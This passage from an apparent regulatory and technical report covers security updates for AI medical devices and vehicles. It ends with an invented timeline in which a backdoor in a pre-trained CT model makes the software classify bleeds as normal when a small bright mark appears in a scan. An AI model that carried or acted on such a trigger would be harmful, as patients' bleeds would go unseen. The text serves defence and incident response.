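Once a correction is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so each week that a hospital delays the update becomes more dangerous. But a hasty update can do more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent. If 100 hospitals each see 500 patients with bleeds a year, and a rushed update means the model finds 94 per cent of bleeds instead of 95, it will miss 500 more a year, which is probably more than an attacker would cause it to miss.

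The maker can reduce the conflict by keeping the parts of the product separate. If it can replace the image-reading program without changing the model, it can release a fix within days and repeat only that program's tests. A new model needs the full set of clinical and security tests.

Releasing an update to a few hospitals first would expose a crash, but probably not a small loss of accuracy in the first week. Five hospitals see about 48 bleeds in a week. A model with a 95 per cent detection rate would miss about 2.4 of them, and one with 92 per cent would miss about 3.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To detect a loss of accuracy, the maker can run the new model silently on copies of the scans that the current model processes, and have radiologists review every case in which the two disagree. This takes far less time than reading all of the roughly 960 scans that five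 hospitals produce in a week.

UN R156 requires that a vehicle can restore its previous software after a failed over-the-air update, or otherwise reach a safe state. Restoring it conflicts with the need to reject old AI models with known weaknesses. The carmaker can satisfy both requirements by raising the lowest permitted version only after the car has started successfully with the new one.

### When AI finds the flaws

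Searching code for exploitable flaws used to take scarce specialists weeks. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA, working with the health research agency ARPA-H, held the final of a contest for systems that do this automatically. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real, previously unknown ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have improved considerably since then.

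Manufacturers can use such tools before release, which favours those that keep their source code and build tools in order. But they also receive more reports, some of which are not worth reading. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer library built into many cars, ended its payments for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many poor submissions, many written with AI. A device maker's SBOM lists such a library as a single entry. If the volunteers who maintain it are overwhelmed, a correction that hundreds of manufacturers need may come late.

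A small increase in vulnerability reports can overwhelm a company. If a device maker's two security engineers can investigate 10 reports a month and 12 arrive, 24 will be waiting after a year. If 40 arrive and only 4 are genuine, the engineers may take months to reach the one describing a flaw that could harm a patient. The maker should therefore require a reproducible example with each report, check automatically whether it works, and rank the reports that pass by possible harm to people.

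Outsiders cannot easily tell how much carmakers' workload has grown, because carmakers send their yearly UN R155 reports to the approval authorities and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. Authorities could publish the number of reported and confirmed flaws without naming the carmakers, which would also show whether a "reasonable timeframe" for corrections is getting shorter.

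### Products that outlive their support

A hospital may keep a CT scanner for 15 years, while the operating system on the server beside it gets security updates for perhaps 10. When those updates end, the maker of the CT software can move the product to a newer operating system, which requires testing the product again. It can also isolate the server so that it communicates only with the scanner and the archive, or tell hospitals to stop using the old version. Isolation helps against intruders on the network, but a backdoor in the model would still respond to its trigger. The maker should announce the end of support years ahead, because hospitals budget far in advance.

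Carmakers have less choice, since UN R155 requires them to deal with threats until no vehicle of the type is still in use. To correct a camera model in 2050, the maker of the motorway system would need the original road recordings, a working copy of the program that converts models to run on a chip from the 2030s, and the signing keys. It would also need a way to send the update to the cars. When US mobile operators switched off their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connected services. Workshops could still install updates, but only in cars whose owners bring them in.

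If a carmaker can no longer fix a dangerous vulnerability in its motorway driving system, it should switch the system off. Owners who paid for the system will object, so the sales contract should state how long the carmaker will maintain it.

### A backdoor in the CT software, day by day

In this invented case, a researcher finds a backdoor in the free pre-trained model that the CT software is built on. A small bright mark in the corner of a scan makes the software classify any bleed as normal. The 100 hospitals that use the software already digitally sign scans at the scanner, so an attacker would have to introduce the mark before signing, for instance by placing a small metal object beside the patient's head. The legal limits are those of the current MDR.

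| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The researcher reports the backdoor. The maker's SBOM shows that versions 3.0 to 3.2 contain the model. The three MDR limits fall on 3, 11 and 16 March. |
| 2 March | The maker saves the weights, training records and logs, then reproduces the flaw. With the mark, the software misses 90 of 95 bleeds that it normally finds. A CSIRT alerts the model's publisher and other users. |
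| 3 March | The maker sends the authority an incomplete first report, which also announces the planned filter. |
| 5 March | Hospitals receive the filter and a field safety notice. The software now puts scans with the mark at the top of the list, with a warning that it has not analysed them. |
| 19 March | Hospitals finish searching their archives for the mark and find none. |
| 31 March | The maker completes a new model, trained from a different starting point on scans stored offline. |
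| 16 April | Clinical tests, a trigger search and an adaptive attack are complete. |
| 19 April | The maker submits the change to its notified body and starts a silent comparison at five hospitals. |
| 18 May | The notified body approves the change. |
| 28 May | The last hospital installs the new version. |
| 31 May | The researcher, the publisher and the maker publish the details together, including the hash of the affected model. |

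The maker reports on 3 March because it can't yet rule out a serious public health threat, which must be reported within two days. If the maker had learned from the archive search on 12 March that a patient with a marked scan had died, it would have had to report the death by 22 March.

At the rates of delay and harm assumed in the earlier risk analysis, switching the software off on 5 March would cause lasting harm to about 680 more patients with bleeds. About 11,500 such patients would pass through the 100 hospitals in the 12 weeks until 28 May, and the hospitals would read all their scans unsorted. The filter protects against the known mark at once and lets the hospitals keep sorting scans, but it does not protect against a second trigger, so the maker continues to search for one until it has replaced the model.

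Four weeks is optimistic for the notified body's review. If the review took six months, hospitals would depend on the filter until the autumn, and the researcher might not agree to delay publication that long. An agreed change control plan would help most at this point, because the notified body would already have approved the procedure for replacing the model and would only need to check the results.

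NIS2 requires no report from the maker in this case, since nobody disrupted its services. If someone had broken into its training server, NIS2 could have required an early warning within 24 hours. Under the proposed Article 87a, the backdoor would not be an actively exploited vulnerability, but it might count as a severe incident because it can undermine an important function of the device. The maker would then have to report it by 31 March, unless its report under Article 87 already covered the event.
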